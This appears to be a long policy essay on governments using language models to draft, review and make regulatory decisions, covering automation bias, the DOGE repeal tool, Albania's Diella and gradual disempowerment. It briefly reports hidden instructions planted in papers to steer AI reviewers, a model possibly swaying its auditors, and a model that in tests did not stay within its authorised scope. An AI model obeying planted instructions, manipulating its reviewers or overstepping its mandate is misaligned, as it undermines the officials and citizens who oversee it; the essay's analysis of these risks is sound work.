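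Looking for errors seems the safest of these uses. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that flagged a mistake in online casino legislation that was costing the state about €2m a month in tax. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, has since encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills. A false alarm takes a lawyer a few minutes to check, and a missed error leaves the bill no worse than before, provided nobody has cut back the ordinary checks because of the tool. Checking for errors also doesn't change a bill's policy choices, unless someone accepts the tool's suggested corrections without reading them.

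One good find doesn't show how well models detect such errors in general, which is still an open question. In McQue's article, the law professor Cary Coglianese suggests having trained people and models look for errors in the same bills and comparing the results. Parliaments have plenty of old bills in which people later found faults, so the experiment would be fairly cheap to run.

### The case for machine drafting

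People also write bad laws. Ryan Calo remarks in the same article that 20-year-old interns write a lot of American legislation, and that a model might do better than some of them. More senior staff then check the interns' work, and they could check a model's in the same way. Coglianese thinks a model can help a legislator produce a first draft, much as a spell checker helps with spelling, but he doubts that it can judge whether a policy will work.

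Fast drafting helps when a minister wants to compare two versions of a clause, or when a small council has no lawyer. It is a weaker guide to how fast governments will make rules. DOGE's plan for mass deregulation promised to save 93% of the working hours, but Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, later observed that the many repeals expected had yet to appear. Writing the text was probably never the slow part. Officials still have to settle the disputed choices, and a draft that hides those choices only delays the argument over them.

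A model can also do consistency checks that people find tedious, such as making sure that "school" has the same meaning throughout a forty-page bill. Its own drafts can be inconsistent, as the two clocks in the baggage draft show, so asking it to check a draft is more reliable than assuming the draft is consistent.

The defenders' best point is that human drafts also contain unexamined choices. A tired lawyer copies last year's definition of "school", and nobody asks whether it should include nurseries. A model that reproduces the most common definition in its training data has done much the same thing. The practical difference is that the lawyer asks questions before drafting, which force the official to work out what she wants. The model will usually just write the clause she asked for. Ascher quotes Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, who warns that people who skip the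 writing can easily skip the thinking too.

The official can avoid much of this by asking the model for questions before it drafts. She gives it the minister's decision and asks it to list everything a drafter would have to settle, with the alternatives and who gains or loses from each. She adds anything it missed, answers the small questions herself and takes the larger ones, such as whether to use "must" or "may", to the minister. The model then writes the clause using the answers, and the legislative lawyer gets both the text and the answers. If the text departs from an answer, the lawyer can see that it is a mistake. This takes perhaps an afternoon instead of 20 minutes, which is still a short time for a rule that will apply outside every school in the country.

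Proofreading has limits, so it also helps to test the text on particular cases before sign-off. For example, the official could see that the invented clause doesn't protect a four-year-old outside a nursery, a pupil crossing a main road, or a child walking home from a match at half past four in December.

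## Human review of what a model has written

Governments that use models to draft policy usually promise that an official will review the result, as the US Department of Transportation does for its final documents. But the official's approval may mean only that she noticed no problems in the limited time she had.

A reviewer's sign-off is a decision only if the reviewer has time to examine the draft, knows enough to judge it, can see the alternatives it leaves out, and can reject it without being penalized. Reviewing a colleague's work requires the same conditions, but a model can make each of them harder to meet.

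### Time

Suppose each of the department's draft rules runs to 300 pages, including evidence and explanations, and a careful reviewer reads 15 pages an hour. One draft takes her 20 hours. If she spends all 1,600 of her working hours a year on reviewing, she can read 80 drafts.

That may have been enough when people wrote them all. Now a model helps the department produce 260 drafts a year, and she has to sign every one. With $n$ drafts of $L$ pages and $H$ hours to read them in, her speed has to be

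$$v = \frac{nL}{H} = \frac{260 \times 300}{1600} \approx 49 \text{ pages an hour}$$

The reviewer has about six hours for each of the 260 drafts, so she has to read more than three times as fast as a careful reader would. She could instead read 80 carefully and sign the other 180 unread, which would at least make it obvious that nobody is reviewing most of them.

These figures are generous, because reading a draft is only part of checking it. If each draft cites 60 sources and the reviewer spends ten minutes on each source, a draft takes 30 hours and she can review only 53 a year.

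People are also especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to attend to, according to older research on automation in aviation, medicine and the military summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Unneeded drafts may add to that load. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that a New York health system had a model draft a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that staff never answered. Staff used only 19.4% of the drafts, and the rest added to what they had to look through.

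### Knowledge

A reviewer who doesn't know the subject can only judge whether a draft sounds right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on identification tasks in which an AI system sometimes gave wrong advice. The West Point group followed the wrong advice significantly less often. Their training may be the reason, although they probably differed from the public in other ways too.

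Reviewers who know the subject may also still be swayed by a persuasive text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters in written conversations about British policy. The debaters had chosen the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours, but the models still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. The models' lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less).

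The models' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers made a model write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

The models in this experiment were instructed to persuade members of the public. An official reading a submission is in a different position, but the model that drafted it may have had much the same instruction if a colleague asked it to "make the case for lower speed limits". Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the more worrying possibility that a model with its own aims could sway the people auditing it.

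Over several years, a department may lose the knowledge its reviewers need. An official learns to notice a missing exception partly by writing rules and having a lawyer send them back. If a model writes the rules, the next generation of reviewers won't get that practice. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automating part of a job can make the rest harder and weaken the skill it requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that automation bias undermines people's competence by discouraging them from reasoning and checking for themselves.

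Some of the best evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish endoscopy centres that had started using AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In examinations done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28% of patients before the centres adopted it and 22% afterwards. Other changes at the centres might explain part of the drop. There seems to be no comparable measurement for officials who review policy, and skill loss would be harder to see in their work because nobody counts the exceptions they miss.

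### Alternatives and omissions

A reviewer who reads "within 300 metres of a school entrance" can ask whether the distance should be 500, but if the draft leaves out nurseries, nothing in the text prompts her to ask about them. Proofreading is particularly bad at finding omissions, and *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) recounts that staff at the Transportation Department feared their job would become proofreading.

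Models also have trouble detecting omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. *For the record*, a review of AI-written medical notes, reports the same weakness in clinicians, who have to notice that something is missing rather than correct something they can see.

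In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher proposes that an agency shouldn't use a model's output where checking it takes about as much effort as doing the work. He gives the example of a lawyer who uses a model to check a rule against court cases. She can read one ruling in perhaps an hour, but to be sure the model hasn't missed any, she has to search for them all herself, so the model saves her no effort.

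How long a model's claim takes to check depends more on the kind of claim than on the difficulty of the original task. A reviewer can check "This study found that deaths fell by 20%" in ten minutes, even if finding the study took a week, but checking "No study found that deaths rose" takes as long as the original search.

It isn't always obvious beforehand whether a model's draft will save work once someone has to check it. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations concluded that models' drafts of replies to patients could add to doctors' editing work in some cases, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). Checking these drafts ought to be quick, since the replies are short and the doctors know the subject. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts save about 20 seconds a message,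 though the strain of reviewing them may cancel out the saving.

Ascher is unsure whether summaries of public comments pass his test. An agency may not be able to check a summary of 5,000 replies without rereading them, but it could measure the model's error rate by having it summarise past consultations that people have already analysed. Relying on that rate seems reasonable as long as the new replies resemble the old ones, though a model that summarised letters about parking well might still miss the timetables in bus companies' replies.

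The principle also assumes that the department is trying to save work. A lawyer who has finished her own search can still ask a model which rulings she missed. She will spend longer in total, but she may find another ruling, which she can check by reading it.

Ascher also wants reviewers to see the prompts used to produce a draft. Sharing them takes almost no effort, and reviewers could then tell when someone had asked for only one side of the case.

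### Freedom to refuse

An official who has the right to reject a draft may still have good reasons to sign it. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes an experiment by the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, a business school, in which managers wanted decision-makers to follow AI advice even when it was poor, and penalised those who departed from it.

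A ministry official who rejects a model's draft may face no more than a missed deadline and a question about why she clears fewer drafts than her colleagues, but that can be enough to discourage her from rejecting one. Everyone knows who caused the delay if she rejects a good draft, while the fault in a bad draft she signs may not surface for years, by which time a dozen other people will have signed it too.

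An official who rejects a model's draft also needs someone who can write a replacement. If the department has let its drafters go, rejecting the model's speed limit clause may mean having no speed limit at all, and she may sensibly prefer a flawed clause to none. Her approval would then be hard to describe as independent, since cutting the drafters had already left her without a choice.

### How often people defer

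In laboratory experiments, people can appear to defer to AI almost completely. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and access to an AI assistant whose accuracy they secretly varied. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, participants accepted its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time. People with the assistant were also more confident than people without it.

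However, volunteers solving puzzles have little reason to check a model's answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the answers, or set tasks outside the participants' jobs. All four that found no automation bias used experts doing realistic work, and the few studies that did find it among such experts had much weaker evidence.

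Three experiments closer to government, published by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in 2023, support the same conclusion. Participants in the Netherlands saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Following advice when it fits what one already believes is called selective adherence.

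For the third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited more than 1,300 civil servants shortly after a scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits. The civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers suspect that the scandal had put them on their guard, so the result may reflect the timing as much as how civil servants usually behave.

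In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that police officers selectively trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations made no difference. An officer who does this will catch a model's mistake when it conflicts with what she already thinks, but not when she would have made the same mistake.

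Most of this research concerns a score or a single recommendation, which an official can compare with her own view. Errors in a page of good prose appear harder to catch. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, epocrates reports, and all but one "sent" at least one faulty reply, according to Medical Economics. The doctors were experts doing a familiar task, though in a simulation with no real patients.

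The doctors in New York ignored most of the model's drafts, so people can clearly reject a model's text outright. Finding the one wrong sentence in an otherwise usable draft seems harder, and policy reviewers face that task most often. There is little evidence on how well policy reviewers in particular do it. The OECD lists automation bias in policy design as a risk that civil servants may need to watch for, and calls for more research.

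### Why a promise of review can do harm

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that weak review can be worse than none. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some protect officials' discretion to override the machine, and some require "meaningful" oversight by an official who also understands the system and weighs other information.

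Green contends that none of these safeguards reliably works. An agency can get around a ban on purely automated decisions by adding a token human signature. Officials with discretion often use it badly. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations can lead people to trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists despite training and direct instructions to check the advice.

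The harm is that Parliament and the public hear that an official reviews every draft, so they ask fewer questions about the system. When something goes wrong, they blame the official who signed the draft instead of the leaders who chose the system and set her workload. In the pedestrian project, the reviewer with 260 drafts would have to explain the missing nurseries, even though whoever gave her six hours per draft had made such a mistake almost certain.

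Green's evidence mostly concerns predictions about individuals, and some later results are more encouraging. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which child-protection workers decided what to investigate with or without an algorithm's risk score. With the score, child injury admissions fell by 21%. The workers didn't follow the score mechanically, and Grimon and Mills calculate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cites work in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations.

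Reviewing text can work too. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians reviewing such notes know what was said in the consultation, but an official who never met the bus companies can't check a summary against her own memory.

Green is right that governments shouldn't assume people can oversee machines, though it is too strong to say that they can't. He wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. For the pedestrian project, that would mean measuring what share of errors the reviewers catch before promising parliament that they will catch them.

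### Ministers and their subordinates

Ministers have always relied on people they can't fully check. The minister won't rerun the regression on pedestrian deaths or read 5,000 letters, but few people would say that her statisticians are governing in her place. Ascher's comparison of models to junior staff draws on this experience. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, likewise analyse AI in public administration using principal–agent theory, which economists and political scientists developed to study how people delegate to one another.

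The comparison is sound in some respects. People don't need to check everything if they have other reasons for trust, such as a good record, and a model can build up a record quickly. A department can test it on a thousand old cases before first using it, which no civil servant would accept. The model also has no budget of its own to protect, unlike the road-safety team that wanted £49m.

Shared errors are a more serious difference. Suppose each of thirty departments has a 5% chance of misreading a new law on consultations. If thirty lawyers work separately, on average one or two will get it wrong, and the other departments may notice. If all thirty departments rely on one model that gives them all the same reading, there is a 5% chance that they all get it wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same, but when the model is wrong, no department is left to notice. Litvak found that different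 models only partly share their blind spots, so using several would help.

Unlike a model, a civil servant also has a career to lose, as the suspension of the four officials in South Africa showed. A department can change supplier, which gives the company a reason to improve its product, but that threat doesn't affect how carefully the current model's draft is written.

A model can also increase how much the minister has to read. When a junior official takes three weeks to write a submission, the delay limits the number of drafts, although nobody designed the system that way. Without that limit, a habit of trust that was reasonable for 80 drafts becomes much riskier with 260. For all these reasons, the comparison supports relying on officials who have properly checked a model's work more than it supports relying on the model itself.

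### What might help

*Planted errors.* The department can hide known mistakes in some drafts and count how many its reviewers find. This is how Biro and colleagues tested the doctors, and it gives an estimate of what is still wrong. If a reviewer finds $s$ of $S$ planted errors and $n$ real ones, the total number of real errors is roughly

$$N \approx n \times \frac{S}{s}$$

Planting known errors in a draft helps estimate how many real ones a reviewer has missed. If she catches six of ten planted errors and twelve real ones, the draft probably had about 20 real errors, of which eight remain. The estimate is too low if the real errors are harder to spot than the planted ones, so some of the planted ones should be omissions, such as a deleted exception for ambulances. Planting errors is a more reliable way to measure review than to improve it, and somebody has to remove them all before the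 rule goes to parliament.

*Independent second drafts.* Two models, or a model and a lawyer, can each write the clause from the minister's decision without seeing the other's version. If the distance is 300 metres in one draft and 500 in the other, the reviewer sees a choice that a single draft would have hidden. Litvak's pooled results give this some support, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which would use up the reviewer's time. Comparing the drafts also won't reveal an omission they share, such as nurseries.

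*Limits on volume.* A department can cap the number of drafts, as Ascher proposes, or their length. If drafts were 100 pages long instead of 300, the reviewer could read 240 a year at her careful speed, which is nearly all of them. A length cap achieves nothing if the other 200 pages move to an annex that she also has to approve. The persuasion experiment indirectly supports shorter texts, because the models lost their advantage when they had to write less and more slowly. No government seems to have tested either kind of limit, but the arithmetic is a strong reason to have one.

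A reviewer can write half a page on what the rule should do and whom it should cover before opening the model's draft, then explain in her own words afterwards why she accepts the text. This gives her a view of her own to compare with the model's. The officials in the experiments usually had one, but the doctors reading finished replies may not have. Selten and colleagues' study of police officers is a reason for caution, because a reviewer who starts with a mistaken view may approve a draft that confirms it.

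She may also ask a model to write the reasons. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that detection software classed over 21% of some 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as written by a language model. The conference prohibited such reviews, and senior scientists in the field could see the reviewers' names. Detection software makes mistakes, but the share is large enough to suggest that prohibiting the use of a model won't be enough. It may work better to have a senior colleague ask her in person why the zone is 300 metres and which streets it would add at 500.

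## Letting a model make the decision

Some governments don't intend officials to review everything a model proposes. Suppose a transport minister decides to have a model, instead of people, set the speed limit on each of the country's residential streets. The model will use collision records, traffic counts and letters from residents.

### By law, by default and by habit

A minister could hand the decision to a model by issuing a regulation that sets the speed limit on each street at whatever figure the model publishes on the first of the month. No council would vote on the figure, and the police could fine anyone who exceeded it. Whether a minister may legally do this is a separate question from what happens if she does.

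She can also let the model decide by default. The model sends each council a list of proposed limits, which take effect after 28 days unless the council objects in writing.

The third way is by habit, which requires no decision from the official. A council officer must approve every limit and can refuse, but she has approved every one for three years and no longer looks at them.

A default matters most for the cases nobody examines. Suppose the model proposes new speed limits for 1,000 streets and 100 of the proposals are mistakes. Council staff have time to check 200 proposals, picked at random, and they spot every mistake among those. Whoever chose the default has decided what happens on the other 800 streets. If limits take effect unless someone objects, the staff stop about 20 mistakes and the other 80 go ahead. If limits take effect only when someone approves them, no mistakes go ahead,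 but about 720 good proposals lapse. The first default may still be better if a wrong limit delays drivers by a minute and a missing limit leads to deaths.

Delegation by habit is harder to recognise, because an officer who always agrees may be agreeing with good proposals. If 5% of the model's proposals were bad and she caught every bad one, the chance of her approving 100 in a row would be $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. So if she does approve 100 in a row, either far fewer than 5% are bad or she isn't checking. Automation bias makes it fairly likely that she isn't checking, and the department could test this by planting a few bad proposals.

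### The American tool for repealing rules

The largest plan of this kind came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). The Washington Post's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* describes a presentation dated 1 July 2025, in which DOGE proposed using an AI tool to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations. DOGE expected about 100,000 of them to be suitable for repeal and aimed to finish by January 2026.

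TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which relays the same reporting, reports that in trials the tool made "decisions" on 1,083 sections of regulation at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks, and handled "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A HUD employee said that it had misread the law. The figures measure how much text the tool processed, not how many of its recommendations were right or how many the staff accepted.

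HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), released later, contains DOGE's instructions to staff for using what was apparently the same tool or a version of it. The software gave a model each section of a regulation and the statutes behind it. The model judged whether the law required the section and entered its answer in a spreadsheet. Policy staff then marked each answer "agree", "disagree" or "exclude", and the software drafted the documents for the repeal. After the public had commented, the software would group the comments into arguments, lawyers would choose which ones to use, and the software would draft the final rule.

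Staff formally had control at every step, as DOGE had promised, but its instructions called the tool's proposed repeals "the default case". Officials could accept a proposed repeal without explanation, but had to write three or four sentences to keep a rule the tool had marked for repeal. Repealing a rule the tool had marked to keep took only one sentence. An official with 300 sections marked for repeal could therefore accept every repeal with 300 clicks, or write about a thousand sentences to keep all the sections.

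The spreadsheet had columns in which policy and legal staff recorded their sign-off. According to the instructions, the software didn't use these columns, so it would apparently have drafted a repeal even if they were blank. Lawyers still had to edit the draft before sending it to the White House office that reviews regulations.

For each repeal, the tool prepared both an ordinary proposal and a direct final rule, which takes effect unless someone submits a serious objection. DOGE told staff to use this faster procedure only for uncontroversial changes. A repeal made this way could take effect without anyone inside or outside the department having argued for it.

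DOGE described the tool as a way to find rules that no statute requires, but three of the nine criteria in the tool's instructions were matters of policy rather than law, such as whether a rule's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits. A rule that makes lorry owners fit mirrors for seeing pedestrians costs them money, and whether it is worth the cost depends on the value placed on a life. The people who wrote the tool's prompt of more than 8,000 words had more say over that judgment than the official who read the answer.

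Nobody outside the government seems to know how often staff disagreed with the tool, which would be the most useful number. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a person familiar with the records said it was unclear whether HUD had repealed any rule on the tool's advice. HUD didn't tell FedScoop whether it had deployed the tool, and its public inventory of AI uses doesn't list the tool. Democracy Forward, the legal group that obtained the records, says it is still waiting for meaningful answers to most of its requests.

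DOGE has broken up. In November 2025 the government's personnel chief, Scott Kupor, said it "doesn't exist", according to Reuters' *DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter* (2025). He then clarified that it had lost its central leadership but that its principles, including deregulation, were still alive, according to MeriTalk's *DOGE Is No Longer a Centralized Entity, OPM Director Says*. Reuters adds that the White House budget office had by then asked DOGE's former representative at HUD, Scott Langmack, to build AI applications to pick out regulations to eliminate.

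The January deadline passed without 100,000 repeals. In July 2026 the administration counted 752 deregulatory actions completed since the previous October and planned another 702, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*. These figures can't be compared with DOGE's target, because one action may repeal many sections, and they don't show how many actions involved a model.

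Some Republicans in Congress want to make this kind of review permanent. A House bill described in FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026) would have an AI tool look for outdated rules every year and let each agency decide what to do about them. Its sponsors say the aim isn't to "make automatic cuts". The bill therefore wouldn't delegate the decision to the tool by law, but an agency that received a long list every year could still end up letting the tool decide by default or by habit.

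### Virginia and the United Arab Emirates

In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a start-up founded that year, as part of a drive to cut regulation by a third. According to McQue, the software scans regulations and guidance for text that could be streamlined. Vulcan's chief executive later disputed what McQue's article said about some of the company's other clients, but not its account of Virginia.

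Youngkin made the AI review compulsory, but agencies could reject its suggestions. An agency with a target to meet has an obvious reason to reject few of them. By Youngkin's own count, the state had already removed more than a quarter of its regulatory requirements before the software arrived, so the final total doesn't show how much the software contributed. Youngkin left office in January 2026. There seems to be no public count of rejected suggestions, and it is unclear how much his successor, Abigail Spanberger, relies on the tool.

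In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office. The Financial Times reported that an AI system would link the country's laws to court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects, and regularly suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking 70% faster. Under the announced plan, the AI would propose changes and the government would still enact them, though headlines described an AI that would write the country's laws.

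Hardly anyone besides the cabinet and the country's rulers can reject a proposal. The national assembly is only advisory and voters can't replace the government, so a poor proposal faces few obstacles once the cabinet has accepted it. In June 2025 the government also announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. There seems to be no public record of which amendments the systems have suggested or whether the cabinet has rejected any.

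### Albania's virtual minister

Albania made stronger claims than any of these governments. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said that it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. The National Information Agency had developed Diella with Microsoft, originally as an assistant on the government's website that helped people obtain official documents.

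The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, Diella, so he could presumably overrule it or switch it off. Parliament approved the new cabinet amid protests from the opposition, which called the appointment unconstitutional. There is no publicly documented tender that Diella decided on its own. The appointment is so far better evidence of what a government wants to promise than of how delegation works.

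In January 2026 The New York Times reported that the director and deputy director of the National Information Agency were under house arrest while prosecutors investigated alleged manipulation of contracts. Neither had been charged at that point. The allegations concern people, not Diella's output, but they show a weakness in Rama's promise. If a machine awards the contracts, anyone who wants to rig a contract has a reason to bribe the people who run the machine.

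### The case for delegation

None of the four cases shows a model making policy well or badly by itself, so the argument for delegation needs other grounds, some of which are strong.

One reason to let a model decide is speed. Many English motorways have signs that lower the speed limit automatically when sensors detect a queue, and control room staff can override them. If a minister had to approve each change, it would come too late to prevent crashes. Sensors and a simple formula are enough for queues, but during a flood a language model could read weather warnings, police logs and emergency calls, and close roads before people drive into the water.

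A model might also be more consistent than local councils. If 300 councils interpret "unreasonable delay to bus services", a bus company may get 300 different answers, whereas one model could apply one interpretation everywhere. A model's answers do vary from run to run, as they did in the experiments on repeated prompts. But a department can reduce that variation in ways it can't with councillors, by fixing the model's version and settings and taking the most common of several answers.

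A model also has no relatives to favour when awarding contracts, and it won't later look for a job at a company it has dealt with. In a country where officials routinely take bribes for contracts, a mediocre but honest procedure could be a great improvement. A model offers less protection against lobbying, because it reads what interested parties send it. In July 2025 Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to judge them favourably, and a company could hide similar text in a bid.

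A model could also take on work that nobody does now, such as reviewing old regulations. Bain and Tsang (2024), writing for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, note that American federal regulations fill more than 200,000 pages and argue that too many outdated rules have built up for people to review manually. They want careful testing first, since a model might oversimplify decades of legal detail. *What If We Could Use AI To Repeal Half of Government Regulations?*, from the personal newsletter From Poverty to Progress, goes further and suggests using AI to eliminate about 1% of existing regulations every month. At that rate, half of them would be gone in under six years ($0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$).

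A steady quota is a poor way to choose which rules to repeal, because the last ones it reached might be the ones worth keeping. But the newsletter has a point about the present system, which also relies on a default. Old rules stand because repealing them takes so much legal work, and in many cases nobody alive has examined whether they should.

The best argument for letting a model decide compares it with the officials who would otherwise do the work, with too much else to do. Suppose a model's speed limits would prevent 100 deaths a year and the councils' limits would prevent 60. Keeping the decision with councillors would then mean 40 more deaths a year, and anyone who wants to keep it there should be able to say what benefit justifies those deaths.

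### Formulas and central banks

Governments already delegate important decisions. Since 1975, US Social Security pensions have risen automatically with consumer prices, without an annual vote in Congress. The original formula, which Congress passed in 1972, mistakenly overcompensated new pensioners for inflation. Economists could show the error by working through the arithmetic, and Congress corrected it in 1977.

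If a formula lowers the speed limit to 20 mph on any street with two serious collisions in three years, residents can check whether the council applied it properly and argue that one collision should be enough. A language model can consider circumstances that the formula leaves out, such as a new school, but residents can't work out in advance what it will decide. They can only see the result and read the model's explanation, which may not describe how it reached that result.

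Central banks are a closer comparison, because they exercise judgement. The Bank of England has set British interest rates since 1997, but elected politicians limit that power. The government gives it a target, currently 2% inflation, and appoints the governor. A committee votes on the rate and publishes how each member voted. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to write an open letter explaining why. In extreme economic circumstances the Treasury can take the decision back, though its order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of parliament approve it.

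Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a legislature should delegate to an independent body. His conditions include a goal the legislature can state clearly, reasonably settled public preferences about that goal, and no big choices about who gains and who loses. Setting speed limits meets these conditions only partly. "Fewer than 300 deaths" is a clear goal, but people disagree about how much delay it is worth, and the limits determine which streets get safer and whose journeys get longer.

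The minister could still copy the Bank's arrangements. She could give the model a mandate to minimise deaths without adding more than a fixed number of hours to journeys, appoint a named official who answers for the speed limits it sets and can lose his job over them, and keep the power to restore the old limits overnight.

The mandate is the weakest part of this, because models don't yet follow instructions reliably, whereas a governor understands what his mandate forbids and knows what will happen to him if he ignores it. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Those tests involved an unreleased model, and a system that can only publish one speed limit per street has much less room to overstep, but they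 are still a good reason to enforce the mandate outside the model. For example, ordinary software could reject any limit below 20 mph or above 40.

### Objections and replies

Even a model that followed instructions perfectly couldn't discover how many hours of drivers' time are worth one life, just as research couldn't settle the weights in a ranking. The usual reply is that the minister can set the value herself and leave the model to apply it. This works well for queues on a motorway, but less well for conflicts she never considered, such as those on a street with a nursery at one end and an ambulance station at the other. If no official sees such a case, the model will decide how to weigh the competing needs.

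Citizens can vote out the minister who installed a model, and they already can't vote out judges or central bankers, so the objection that they can't vote out the model itself is weaker than it first sounds. It is stronger if voters don't know that a model is setting the limits, or if a new minister couldn't do without one.

The company that supplies the model also gains influence over policy. An update could unintentionally make the model favor drivers slightly more, and the new limits would take effect on the first of the month. Monique Priestley, the Vermont legislator who uses models to research bills, told McQue that she worries about AI companies steering the models that help to write laws about AI. She was surprised that when she asked a model about AI's harms, it gave her evidence against itself. That is mildly reassuring, but a company that wanted to influence her probably wouldn't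 start with such an obvious question. A government can protect itself by running a fixed version of an open-weight model on its own computers. The company then can't change the model, but its training has already shaped which limits the model tends to choose.

A single model would also repeat a mistake, such as leaving out nurseries, in every town at once. Defenders reply that an engineer can also correct it everywhere at once, whereas 300 councils may repeat their separate mistakes for decades. This is true once somebody has noticed the mistake, which may take a long time. Suppose four children a year die near nurseries and the model's error raises that to six. Annual deaths vary by chance, so the extra deaths would take about four years to reach twice the normal variation (8 extra deaths, against a standard deviation of $\sqrt{16} = 4$). Introducing the model in a few towns first would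 limit the harm, but with fewer deaths to count, the error would take even longer to detect.

The most far-reaching objection is that people might be unable to take the task back. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. Governments, economies and cultures serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to run them. A state needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its police, and those citizens can refuse. If AI does more of this work, the state loses a practical reason to look after them. Each replacement may be sensible by itself, since the machine is cheaper or better and anyone who holds back falls behind competitors. When people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to keep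 their influence in the others, because a company that earns its money without workers can use that money to lobby for laws that suit it.

A model that sets speed limits is a very small part of that story. The argument depends on AI becoming good enough to replace people in almost every important role, and on people failing to organise against the change while they still can. Neither is certain. Citizens whom governments didn't depend on economically have still won rights, such as pensions for people too old to work, although usually with the help of workers' votes.

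The narrower version is harder to dismiss. After ten years of automatic limits, the minister could still legally switch the model off, but the engineers who used to set the limits would have retired without being replaced. The other replies (voting out the minister, changing supplier and correcting a widespread mistake) also depend on someone being able to do the job without the model, at least for a while.

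The department could keep that ability by having engineers set the limits in a different tenth of the country each year. This would cost money and, if the model is better, lead to some extra deaths, so the department would be tempted to cut it. But it would also provide a comparison group, which is the only good way to learn whether the model is better.

### What citizens accept

Polls suggest that many people would welcome government by AI. In a 2019 survey by IE University in Spain, a quarter of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In the university's 2021 survey, 51% supported giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. These answers may partly reflect people's opinions of their politicians, since respondents did not have to say how the algorithm would work or what it would decide.

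Experiments that describe the alternatives give less encouraging results. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) had 572 people assess decisions made by EU politicians, by an AI system, or by the two together. Participants rated politicians acting alone highest for giving citizens a say. They saw no difference between politicians alone and politicians working with AI in the fairness of the process or the quality of the results. They tended to see an AI system deciding alone as illegitimate.

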